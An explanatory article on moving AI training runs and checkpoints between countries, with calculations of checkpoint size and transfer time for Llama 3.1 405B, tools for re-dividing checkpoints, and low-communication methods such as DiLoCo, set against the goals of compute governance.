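# Moving AI training runs and checkpoints between countries, and what it means for compute governance

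## Training runs, checkpoints and compute rules

A training run is the whole computation that turns data into one trained AI model. For a large language model, it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Governments that want some control over AI have taken an interest in training runs because they need so much hardware. Regulating AI through chips, data centres and amounts of computation is called compute governance ("compute" means computing power). However, a run can take place wholly abroad, stop in one country and resume in another, or go on in several countries at once. Whether compute governance still works in those cases depends on how the run is built and what exactly the rules regulate.

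### Weights, optimizer state and checkpoints

A model of this kind is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights, which start out random. In each step of a training run, the chips pass a batch of data through the model, measure the error, and calculate the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. A part of the program called the optimizer then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Whoever holds the weights can run the model or train it further.

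Adam, the usual optimizer for large models, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, of the gradient g, and v, of its square. At each step, m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g². Leaving small corrections aside, Adam then moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v. The constants β₁ and β₂ are just below one, so m and v reflect many earlier steps, with recent steps counting more. These averages are the optimizer state. Restarting a run from the weights alone would reset them to zero, and the run would need some further training to rebuild them.

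A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training run needs to continue. *FastPersist* (2024), a paper on faster saving, lists the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each weight update should be). *Goku* (2025), a paper on a family of video-generating models, adds the state of the random-number generators. By the count in *FastPersist*, optimizer state makes up about twelve of every fourteen bytes in the file.

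Nothing else has to carry over from one step to the next, so a run can stop and resume. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a diagnostic procedure used at Meta. Engineers fix the order of the data and force every operation to give the same output for the same input. Repeated runs then reach equivalent checkpoints after the same number of steps, so a checkpoint that deviates reveals a faulty machine. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this exactness, and a resumed run may differ slightly from an uninterrupted one.

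Developers routinely stop and restart runs because hardware breaks. On a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training), Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. If every chip has to go back to the last checkpoint together, recovery takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, so that only the group with the fault reloads while the others keep training. This raises the share of time spent training to 80%. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), on the training platform of the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a save roughly every five minutes, so that a breakdown loses at most five minutes of work. A developer who pauses a run to move it therefore uses the same save and restart systems that any large run already has.

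The saved state does not have to be loaded onto the same machines either. *Goku* describes using software that re-divides a checkpoint for a larger or smaller number of chips. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save an extra checkpoint when online services need the chips back, and can resume on a cluster with a different number of GPUs. Both examples involve a change in the number of chips, and they do not show that a run would move as easily to chips from another maker.

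### Three ways across a border

In an **offshore run**, a developer trains a model entirely in another country and then brings the weights home. A company that cannot get enough chips where it is based might rent them in a foreign data centre, send its code and data there, and download the finished weights.

A **sequential run** stops at one site and resumes at another from a transferred checkpoint. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SkyNomad*, did this on Amazon's cloud with a small job, the further training of a model with 4 billion weights. To save money, their scheduler uses discounted machines that the cloud provider may take back at any moment. The job ran in the western United States until Amazon reclaimed its machine after 5.6 hours. It continued in Ohio, moved to Tokyo at hour 13, paused, resumed in Frankfurt at hour 20, and returned to Ohio a few hours later because a cheaper machine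 had become available there. Each restart took about six minutes, including loading the checkpoint. Because the whole job fitted on one machine, the experiment shows how the procedure works but not what it would cost for a frontier model. With a model of 14 billion weights, the scheduler mostly switched between zones of the same region because the larger checkpoint was expensive to send.

In **simultaneous training at several sites**, data centres or individual machines in different countries train the same model at the same time and exchange updates throughout. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on GPUs on several continents. The GPUs communicated over ordinary internet connections and synchronised only once every 38 minutes (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025).

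In an offshore run, the weights cross the border at the end. In a sequential run, a full checkpoint crosses at every move, and in simultaneous training, a stream of updates crosses for as long as the training lasts. No chip has to cross a border during any of these.

### Distributed and decentralised training

Simultaneous training takes two forms, which policy writing often conflates. Engineers used to call any training on more than one GPU "distributed". Every frontier run now uses many GPUs, so that definition no longer distinguishes between them, and Kryś and colleagues propose a new one. They classify runs by how many places the chips are in and how many parties contribute them.

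Under their definitions, **distributed training** uses several physically distant pools of chips under one coordinating party, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. **Decentralised training** uses chips provided by a community of contributors, with no central coordinator, and their example is INTELLECT-1. They use xAI's Grok 3 as an example of the older arrangement, in which one party trains a model at one site. The remaining combination, many parties pooling chips at one site, has no known example, and they mark it with a question mark.

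Companies turn to distributed training largely because of electricity. The biggest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain at one site. The people behind decentralised projects mostly want open models that no large company controls. Both groups use low-communication training, in which distant sites train separately for many steps between exchanges of updates. This often makes the exchanges up to 500 times less frequent.

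A distributed run has a company in charge that a regulator can address, whereas a fully decentralised run would have no central coordinator. New machines could join without anyone's approval, other machines would check their work using cryptographic proofs, and the network would reorganise itself when a machine dropped out. No project had got that far in 2025, and slides by Kryś and colleagues on the same work list the absence of a central coordinator as still "to be achieved". INTELLECT-1 is therefore better seen as a step towards full decentralisation than as an example of it.

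Neither term implies that a training run crosses a border. The public does not know how far apart the data centres used to train GPT-4.5 were. A distributed run inside one country raises few of the legal questions that the same run would raise if it were split between two countries.

### Four properties of compute

Before the present rules existed, Hwang (2018) argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning is a physical task that takes place "somewhere". He expected the use of finished models to spread to phones and other devices, while training, which needs many chips and a lot of energy, would stay in a fairly small number of central facilities. He noted that methods in which many separate processors train locally and share updates might change this.

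Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the case for compute governance its standard form. They claim four properties for compute:

- *Detectable.* Large-scale training needs thousands of chips, and these need power, cooling and a building. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling.
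- *Excludable.* Someone who wants to use a chip must either possess it or rent it, and whoever has it can refuse, in the crudest case by pulling out the cable. While one user occupies a chip, another cannot.
- *Quantifiable.* Inspectors can count chips, and chips have measurable speeds.
- *Produced by a concentrated supply chain.* One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with lithography machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPU design when the paper appeared.

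They rate compute "high" for detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. They rate a trained model "low" for detectability and quantifiability, "medium" for excludability, and "high" only for concentration of supply. This comparison matters for mobile runs because an offshore or sequential run moves the model, finished or half-finished, across the border while the chips stay where they are.

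The four properties depend on a fixed site to very different degrees. Detectability depends on it most, since it comes from having a great deal of hardware in one place. Sastry and colleagues concede that spreading training over many data centres might undermine it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100 chips and could use twenty data centres with 5,000 each, so that inspectors would have to watch clusters of that smaller size as well. The building used for an offshore run is just as conspicuous, but it is in another government's territory. With a sequential run, both buildings may be easy to see, but nothing visible from outside connects the work in one with the work in the other. Even when a run stays at one site, finding the data centre does not identify the model inside it, and Sastry and colleagues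 note that the operator has to monitor and report that.

Quantifiability is a mixed case because it covers both the capacity of a set of chips and the amount of computation that went into a particular model. An inspector can establish the chips' capacity on the spot. The computation is measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), and if a run used several sites, somebody has to collect the records from all of them and add them up.

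Excludability depends less on where the chips are than on who controls them. An operator can turn a customer away wherever the customer's checkpoint came from, but a government can compel that refusal only if it has some jurisdiction over the operator. The supply chain is concentrated wherever training takes place, because advanced chips come from the same few firms whichever country they end up in.

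### What a rule can attach to

Legislators can choose among several things to regulate, and current or former rules include an example of each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys most of them. The US issued Executive Order 14110, cited below, in October 2023 and revoked it in January 2025.

| A rule can attach to | What it regulates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The site | A data centre or cluster | Executive Order 14110 made companies report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters |
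| The chip | Sale, export or possession of hardware | US export controls of 2022 and 2023 restrict advanced AI chips for China |
| The customer | Whoever rents computing power | Executive Order 14110 told US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers |
| The developer | Whoever trains the model | Executive Order 14110 obliged companies to notify the government before a frontier training run |
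| The model | The trained system, including its weights | The EU AI Act presumes "high impact capabilities" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |

One law can set a test for the model and place duties on its developer. Under the European compute threshold, a model trained with more than a set amount of computation triggers legal duties for its developer, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

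The customer has its own row because the owner of the chips and the user are often different people. According to Sastry and colleagues, most AI development happens on rented chips that the user reaches over a network. This is usually called remote access, and it is the subject of a US rule of November 2026. Know-your-customer checks, which banks have long had to make, require a provider to establish who its customer is and who owns or controls that customer. Ansari considers such checks straightforward for a single provider. The checks become difficult when a customer whom one provider has refused spreads the work over several others, perhaps in other countries.

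He also points out a weakness unrelated to borders, which is that the European threshold, the former American order and the British arrangement, under which developers voluntarily let a government institute test their models, all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves. None of the three jurisdictions has set up an independent technical check on those figures.

### The dispute

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about how mobile training affects compute governance. Sastry and colleagues think that as long as bigger runs yield better models, a small number of actors will build the most capable ones, and regulators can reach those actors through their compute. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), which proposes splitting training into pieces that consumer machines can handle, presents decentralised training as a direct attack on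 the bottleneck that makes compute governance powerful. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls remain relevant because low-communication methods change how developers use chips without reducing how many they need. They also want better customer checks. Others would regulate the weights, arguing that these are what the developer ultimately wants, wherever the computing took place.

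## Calculations of how long a paused run takes to move

The delay in a sequential run depends mainly on the checkpoint's size and the speed of the line that carries it. Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, is a good example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes its training in unusual detail. Larger models have appeared since, but checkpoint size and transfer time grow in proportion to the number of weights, so a model ten times as large takes ten times as long to send.

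### The size of a checkpoint

Large models usually train with numbers of two different lengths. The chips do most of their multiplication with weights stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), which is fast. A single update is often too small to change a 16-bit number, however, so the optimizer also keeps a more exact "master" copy of every weight in 32 bits (4 bytes). Adam's two running averages, m and v, normally take another 4 bytes each. The full state therefore needs

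2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight.

For 405 billion weights, this comes to 5.67 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes), of which the 16-bit weights make up 0.81 TB. These sizes are calculated and are not Meta's own figures. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, gives 980 gigabytes (GB) for the checkpoint of a model with 70 billion weights, which is also exactly 14 bytes per weight. Engineers often count the master copy as part of the optimizer state, as *FastPersist* does when it attributes 12 of every 14 bytes to that state.

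Some developers leave the 16-bit weights out of the checkpoint, because a program can recreate them by rounding the master copy. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) stores only the three 32-bit numbers for each weight, which would reduce the Llama checkpoint to 4.9 TB.

Shorter number formats shrink the training state less than they shrink the finished model. If the chips multiplied 8-bit weights but the optimizer stayed the same, the state would shrink only from 14 bytes per weight to 13. A developer who also stored both averages in 16 bits would need 9 bytes per weight, or 3.6 TB. Storing the finished model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would halve its size.

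Using more chips doesn't enlarge the checkpoint much. In data-parallel training, groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and work on different data. *Green Distributed AI Training* (Tomei, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer needs to save only one copy, so adding more groups doesn't change the file's size.

### Transfer times

The transfer time in seconds is T = 8S/B, where S is the size in bytes and B is the speed of the line in bits per second. The table applies this formula to the finished weights, the full checkpoint and the training data.

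| What crosses the border | Size | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 0.81 TB | 18 hours | 1.8 hours | 11 minutes | 65 seconds |
| Full checkpoint | 5.67 TB | 5.3 days | 12.6 hours | 76 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Training data | 60 TB | 56 days | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes |

A household connection typically runs at about 100 Mbit/s, while Tomei and colleagues assume 10 Gbit/s between regions of Amazon's cloud. These times are optimistic because other traffic may share the line and long-distance connections often fall short of their rated speed. At half its rated speed, a 10 Gbit/s line would take two and a half hours to move the full checkpoint.

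Even so, a 76-minute transfer would add less than a thousandth to the length of the run. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP take at least 67 days. A developer who moved the run every week would still lose under 1% of the time to transfers. Ordinary breakdowns can cause longer delays. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and kept the chips doing useful training for just over 90% of the time, so it may have lost as much as five days.

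If 16,384 GPUs stand idle for 76 minutes, the developer loses about 20,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, this costs about $41,000, compared with $53 million for the whole run. If the checkpoint moved over a 100 Mbit/s line, the pause would waste 2 million GPU-hours, or about $4 million. A developer who rents both clusters throughout the transfer pays twice these amounts. A developer who gives up the old cluster after the save, and starts paying for the new one when the checkpoint arrives, avoids most of the cost.

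If only a slow line were available, a developer could leave out Adam's averages and send just the 32-bit weights. These total 1.62 TB and would take 36 hours to send at 100 Mbit/s, instead of more than five days. The averages depend mostly on recent gradients. Lian and colleagues trained with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and at those settings, old gradients make up less than 5% of either average after 60 steps (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Sixty steps of the Llama run took about six minutes. However, the first updates after the restart would be based on very few gradients and might disturb the model, so the developer would probably have to begin with smaller updates. The calculation covers only the time needed to rebuild the averages, so it can't rule out damage to the model.

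### The training data

The training data is about ten times as large as the checkpoint. Meta trained the model on roughly 15 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, too many to number in 16 bits, so a program would normally store each token in the data as a 4-byte number. Storing the data as plain English text would take about the same space, since a token covers 3.94 characters on average. Either way, the data takes up about 60 TB before compression.

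Unlike the checkpoint, the training data doesn't change with every step, so a developer can copy it to the destination weeks before the run pauses. Engineers can also carry it on hard drives, as a Chinese team reportedly did on a trip to Malaysia. The data doesn't all have to be there when the run restarts. A run that reads 60 TB in 67 days needs about 83 Mbit/s, so even a 100 Mbit/s line could deliver the text as fast as the chips read it.

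### A case where the transfer is too slow

Tomei and colleagues class the checkpoints of large language models as infeasible to move, but they assume a deadline that a developer who moves a run once in two months wouldn't have. They simulated five small data centres next to renewable power plants, where jobs run on surplus electricity and move elsewhere when it runs out. A surplus lasts about 2.5 hours, and they allow at most a tenth of that, 15 minutes, for a move. At 10 Gbit/s, the Llama checkpoint would take an hour longer than the limit allows.

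Their classification is also stricter than their own formula. They list a model with 70 billion weights as infeasible, even though its checkpoint, which they put at 280 GB, would take less than four minutes to send at 10 Gbit/s. Their other objection, which is more relevant to large runs, is that a state divided among many GPUs would take too long to reassemble and send, so they studied only jobs that fit on one GPU. Measurements on large clusters show that the reassembly, at least, is fast.

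### From the last save to the next step

Before the final save, every chip has to stop at the same point. Chips in a large run constantly add up their results, and if one froze while the others waited for its contribution, the whole job would hang. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft's scheduler for AI jobs handles this. When a stop order arrives, the processes pass it to each other through the same channel they use for training, then stop together within two steps.

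The save itself takes about a minute. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, took 51 seconds to save a model that also has 405 billion weights, using 8,960 GPUs. Training paused for only 0.6 seconds of that because the system copies the state into ordinary memory and writes it to storage in the background. A developer about to leave the site has to wait the full 51 seconds. Storage at the largest companies could be faster. Meta's could sustain 2 TB per second, enough to write 5.67 TB in about three seconds.

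The engineers then have to check that nothing is missing or damaged. Each GPU saves its own share of the state, so the checkpoint consists of thousands of files, which would average about 350 megabytes for the Llama run. ByteDance's system marks a save as finished only after checking that the checkpoint is complete. After the transfer, engineers can calculate each file's checksum (a short number derived from its contents) at both ends and compare the two. This means reading every file again, but a large cluster can do that quickly. ByteDance's 8,960 GPUs loaded their whole checkpoint in 129 seconds.

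#### Re-dividing the checkpoint

The new site will seldom have the same number of chips as the old one, and files saved in one layout of chips don't fit another. Meta, for example, divided the layers of its model into 16 successive stages, split the calculations within each layer among 8 GPUs, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement, for a total of 16 × 8 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. The run had begun on 8,192 GPUs and later doubled in size, so Meta faced this problem within a single run.

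ByteDance's engineers used to write a special script for each change of layout. A separate job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded it again, which took an average of 31 minutes when resuming a run. Their newer system records where each piece of the checkpoint belongs in the complete model, and each GPU uses that record to find the pieces it needs when loading. A model with 70 billion weights moved from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800 in 62 seconds, and from 4,800 to 2,400 in 54 seconds. These times cover only the weights and the optimizer state.

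Others have built similar tools. Distributed Checkpoint, part of the widely used PyTorch software, can re-divide a checkpoint during loading. For a model with 4 billion weights going from 32 GPUs to 64, Wan and colleagues found that it took 75 seconds, compared with 16 for their own system. Lian and colleagues convert the saved files into a common format that any layout can load, with separate files for the master weights and each of the two averages. Conversion and loading together took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as an ordinary load. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes another system, Unified Checkpoint, which resumes training from a single complete checkpoint after a change in the number of machines.

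Re-dividing checkpoints is now routine. In six months, ByteDance's platform did it 1,870 times to resume a model's main training, about 13,000 times to move a model from one training stage to the next, and almost 20,000 times to test a model.

#### Finding the place in the data

A resumed run also has to continue at the right place in the data, or the model will train on some text twice and miss other text. Restoring this place was the slowest part of re-division at ByteDance. Each program that feeds data to the GPUs has its own position in the files and holds text that it has read but not yet used. When Wan and colleagues included this information, moving from 2,400 GPUs to 4,800 took 401 seconds instead of 62. Only some of the machines hold the information, so the rest have to wait for them. When training video models, the unused data can reach 20 GB.

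#### Checking the loss curve

Engineers check a restart by watching whether the loss, the measure of the model's error, continues along its previous path. The match can be exact when the layout stays the same. When ByteDance resumed a production run of a 175-billion-weight model on 2,080 GPUs, the loss was identical before and after.

A new layout changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore the rounding. Lian and colleagues trained a small model with 350 million weights for 100 steps and then continued it in ten other layouts. They write that the loss stayed within 0.02 of the original run, but their table shows gaps of up to 0.08 at step 180, where the original run had a loss of 7.42. Some resumed runs did slightly better than the original and others slightly worse, which suggests random variation more than damage, but the test covered only the first 200 steps of a small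 model. Lian and colleagues also resumed BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, in a new layout after more than 94,000 steps, and the loss curve continued smoothly.

Some differences in loss between layouts do come from faults: Meta's engineers compared the loss under several layouts and found numerical problems that they had to fix. A developer would therefore want to keep the old checkpoint for a while after a move. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings is the most practical remedy when the loss suddenly jumps, and some teams save as often as every step for this reason.

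In total, saving, sending, loading and re-dividing the Llama checkpoint would take about an hour and a half over a 10 Gbit/s line, or roughly 20 minutes over a 100 Gbit/s line. These estimates combine measurements from different companies and models, and assume that the new cluster is ready.

### Systems that move running jobs

Microsoft designed Singularity to move any AI job between machines, data centres or regions without changes to the user's code. Its scheduler treats the company's chips around the world as a single pool and sends jobs wherever there is spare capacity. An ordinary checkpoint contains only what the training program was written to save. Singularity instead takes a snapshot of the running program, down to the instruction it was about to execute, so the job repeats no work after the move.

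Shukla and colleagues moved a job that was training a model with 8 billion weights on 32 GPUs. The move took 141 seconds, 98 of which were spent uploading the state to Microsoft's cloud storage and downloading it again. The snapshot was about 175 GB, well above the 112 GB that 14 bytes per weight would give. Moving the job to half as many GPUs took 228 seconds. The paper doesn't state how far apart the machines were, so the 98 seconds can't be used as the time for a transfer between continents.

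Several systems from 2026 reduce the work before and after the transfer:

- *MonkeyTree* (2026) moves parts of a job to other machines in the same cluster to relieve crowded network links. It sent a 12 GB piece of a checkpoint in 1.07 seconds at 90 Gbit/s and spent another 9 seconds on preparing and loading it.
- *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) does without a stored checkpoint. GPUs send the state directly to each other, leaving as much of it in place as possible, and a change of layout takes seconds. The method is meant for clusters where training shares the chips with finished models that serve users.
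- *TensorHub* (2026) sends weights between two data centres during reinforcement learning, in which some chips generate answers and others train the model on them. Each receiving GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new weights, in a training step of 68 seconds, because the line between the sites was the bottleneck. With a spare copy at the second site to receive the weights in the background, the wait on that copy fell to 0.21 seconds.

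The first two cover only transfers within a cluster, and *TensorHub* sends the weights without the optimizer state, so none of the three measures a full checkpoint moving between countries. The *SkyNomad* experiment did move one between continents, but only for a small model. For a large run, the transfer time between sites still has to be calculated with the formula.

Some developers already send checkpoints away from the training cluster. *Compass* (2024) reports that its developers had to restart their system at least 20 times while training a language model for South-east Asia. They sent every checkpoint, about 100 GB each, to a remote store and deleted the local copy, so that they could resume from any of them. A team that works this way has already uploaded its latest checkpoint when it decides to move.

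### What the new site needs

These calculations do not cover whether a suitable cluster is free at the destination. If the Llama run had moved at its midpoint to a site with the same chips, it would have needed about 34 more days to finish. With a quarter as many GPUs, the second half would have taken more than four months. Far fewer GPUs are needed to hold the checkpoint in memory. 71 GPUs with 80 GB each could hold its 5.67 TB, although training would need extra room for gradients and intermediate results. At the same speed per chip, those 71 GPUs would take about 21 years to finish the run from the midpoint.

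The chips also need power and fast connections. Meta's 16,384 GPUs could draw 11.5 megawatts, not counting other equipment or cooling. When the GPUs paused or restarted together, the data centre's consumption could change by tens of megawatts, which strained the electricity grid. Each GPU had a 400 Gbit/s connection to the others, forty times the speed of the 10 Gbit/s line in the example. A site with slower internal links might load the same checkpoint without trouble but train much more slowly.

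Moving a run to another maker's chips is harder than changing the number of chips, because the training software depends on the kind of chip. Programs control Nvidia's chips through its CUDA software and AMD's through its ROCm, and Meta had adapted Nvidia's communication library to its own network. Microsoft designed Singularity for several kinds of chip, but the version that Shukla and colleagues tested worked only with Nvidia's and could resize a job only among chips of one type. Lian and colleagues also ran their tests on Nvidia chips, of two generations. The values in a checkpoint don't depend on the chip, and Lian and colleagues note that their 32-bit files allow training to continue in either of the two common 16-bit formats.

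The effect of staff is harder to quantify. Meta's engineers had to intervene heavily only three times in 54 days because automatic tools dealt with the other interruptions. The engineers had built those tools for clusters they knew well, whereas a team in a rented data centre abroad would have to diagnose faults in unfamiliar machines, perhaps remotely.

A week's wait for a free cluster would be more than a hundred times as long as the 76-minute transfer. Slowing the transfer would therefore do little to hinder a sequential run, but restricting who can buy or rent a large cluster at the destination could stop it.

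## Experiments in training one model at distant sites

Moving a paused training run to another country requires a network connection between the two countries for about an hour. Training at several sites at once requires a connection for the whole run, and a slow one delays every round of training. Since 2023, researchers have found ways to cut the traffic between sites several hundredfold. Loosely organised groups have used such methods to train models with up to 72 billion weights over the internet.

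### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In data-parallel training, groups of chips average their gradients at every step so that their copies of the model all make the same update and don't drift apart. No group can finish a step until it receives the average.

A gradient contains one number per weight. For Llama 3.1 405B, at 2 bytes per number, that is 810 GB. Each step of Meta's training run took about six seconds. If Meta had divided the run between two sites joined by a 10 Gbit/s line, exchanging gradients after each step would have taken almost 11 minutes. The chips would have spent less than 1% of their time computing, and the 67-day run would have lasted about 20 years.

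The eight GPUs that shared each layer's calculations had to exchange intermediate results many times during a single step. Developers keep that traffic within one building. Most methods for training across distant sites change only how often complete copies of the model are synchronized.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. One round works as follows:

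1. All M sites start from the same weights, θ_old, and each has its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. Site m ends up with weights θₘ.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, θ_old − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer applies the average to θ_old. All sites start the next round from the result.

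As a formula:

Δ = (1/M) Σₘ (θ_old − θₘ)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

The simplest outer optimizer is θ_new = θ_old − ηΔ, where η sets the size of the update. Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites train it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, and their average, Δ, is 0.08. With η = 1, the new weight is 0.92, the average of the two sites' weights.

DiLoCo worked better with Nesterov momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. The outer optimizer usually keeps a running sum u, updates it to μu + Δ, and then sets θ_new = θ_old − η(Δ + μu), where μ is typically 0.9.

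Adam's running averages stay at the site that produced them, so each site sends one number per weight in each round, far less than a full checkpoint.

### Bandwidth for two sites and for many

If the chips wait during each exchange, the share of time that they spend computing is

U = HC / (HC + 8S/B),

where C is the length of a step in seconds, S the size of an update in bytes, and B the speed of the line in bits per second. Take a model with 100 billion weights and send one byte for each. An update is then 100 GB, which takes 80 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. If a step lasts 20 seconds and the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, they compute for 2,000 seconds between exchanges, and U is 96%. Exchanging after every step would reduce U to 20%. On a 1 Gbit/s line, with 100 steps between exchanges, U would be 71%.

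This calculation is for two sites. If M sites pass partial sums around a ring, each has to send 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the update. For eight sites, that is 1.75 times the size of the update, and U falls only to 93%. If each of the eight sites instead downloads the other seven updates separately, the exchange takes 560 seconds and U falls to 78%.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated the bandwidth that Llama 3.1 405B would need between sites:

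| Steps between exchanges | Gbit/s for 50% of time computing | Gbit/s for 95% of time computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 126.5 | 323.8 |
| 10 | 19.3 | 184.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 33.9 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 13.3 |

They assumed steps of 26 seconds. With steps as short as Meta's, the sites would need roughly four times these speeds.

### Overlap and compression

In *Streaming DiLoco with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) changed the method in three ways. They divided the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanged the fragments at different times, which avoids a burst of traffic at the end of the round. They let the sites keep training while a fragment was in transit, and merged the result when it arrived. They also rounded each number to 4 bits before sending it.

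These changes almost eliminate the waiting in the 100-billion-weight example. The version that Douillard and colleagues simulated has 108 layers, divided into 36 fragments. At 4 bits per weight, one fragment is about 1.4 GB and takes 11 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s, so it arrives before a 20-second step has finished. In their simulations, models with 1, 10 and 100 billion weights could all compute for 95% of the time on lines of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, while ordinary training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s respectively. Larger models don't need much faster lines because the length of a step grows faster than the size of an update.

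Overlap makes updates arrive late. A delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, but Douillard and colleagues advise staying within five. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports worse results for a version of overlap without the fragments, the details of which were checked with Douillard's team. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the loss spiked when updates were merged, and the run broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings from the 2025 paper. The fragments seem to keep the training stable as well as spreading out the traffic.

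The method also needs more memory. Besides the weights and Adam's two averages, a site must store θ_old and the outer optimizer's running sum, so it keeps five numbers per weight instead of three. Most of the extra numbers can be kept in ordinary memory until the chips need them.

### Loss compared with a single site

In their main 2023 experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 ordinary steps, eight groups of chips trained separately for 128 rounds of 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely next tokens. Ordinary training with the same computation and data reached 15.30. The researchers gave the groups different kinds of text, which made little difference to the final result.

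However, a single group that made eight times as many updates reached a perplexity of 14.72 with the same computation, though it took eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore used eight groups at once better than the ordinary method did, but it got less out of the computation than slower training on one group.

The 2025 experiments used larger models but only two groups of chips. A model with 1 billion weights trained on 25 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.66 with Streaming DiLoCo and 2.67 with ordinary training. Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 TB over the whole run, compared with 441 TB for ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues calculated that the run would take 0.88 hours on a 1 Gbit/s line instead of 109 hours, and that either method would take 0.67 hours on an infinitely fast line. With ten times as much text, both methods reached a loss of 2.45. The two models scored similarly on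 most standard tests, but the one trained with Streaming DiLoCo did about two percentage points worse on a set of easy science questions.

Charles and colleagues then tested how the penalty depends on model size and the number of sites. They tuned the settings separately for models of up to 2.4 billion weights, with 30 steps between exchanges. Training across eight sites raised the loss by 3.9% for the smallest model (35 million weights) but by only 1.1% for the largest (2.4 billion). With two sites, the largest model did slightly better than under ordinary training.

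From this they conclude that DiLoCo improves with scale. Their results for four sites are less clear and don't show the penalty disappearing as models grow. The penalty fell from 2.0% at 35 million weights to 0.26% at 2.4 billion, but was 0.27% at 4 billion and 0.29% at 10 billion. They predicted the settings for those last two models instead of tuning them, so better settings might have lowered the loss.

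A single site can also do better than ordinary training. Charles and colleagues ran DiLoCo at one site, where it saves no communication, and found that the outer optimizer alone lowered the loss. For a model with 10 billion weights, DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.086 at both one and two sites and 2.096 at four, compared with 2.090 for ordinary training. Using four sites therefore raised the loss by about 0.5% compared with the best single-site run.

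All three papers count training time in steps or calculate it for an idealised network. They are good evidence of how well the models learn, but weaker evidence of how training runs over real long-distance lines.

### Runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, the model with 10 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained on several continents, was such a test. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) lists companies such as Hugging Face as contributors of computing power, along with contributors identified only by usernames. At most 14 machines took part at once, with 112 H100 chips in total. They alternated between training for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and exchanging updates for 8.3 minutes on average, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. The machines sent one byte per weight, so if they passed the sums around a ring, the exchange averaged only about 300 Mbit/s.

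The INTELLECT-1 run had no matching run at a single site, so its loss can't be compared directly with that of ordinary training. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as much text, scored 41.7%. Differences in the data could explain much of this gap.

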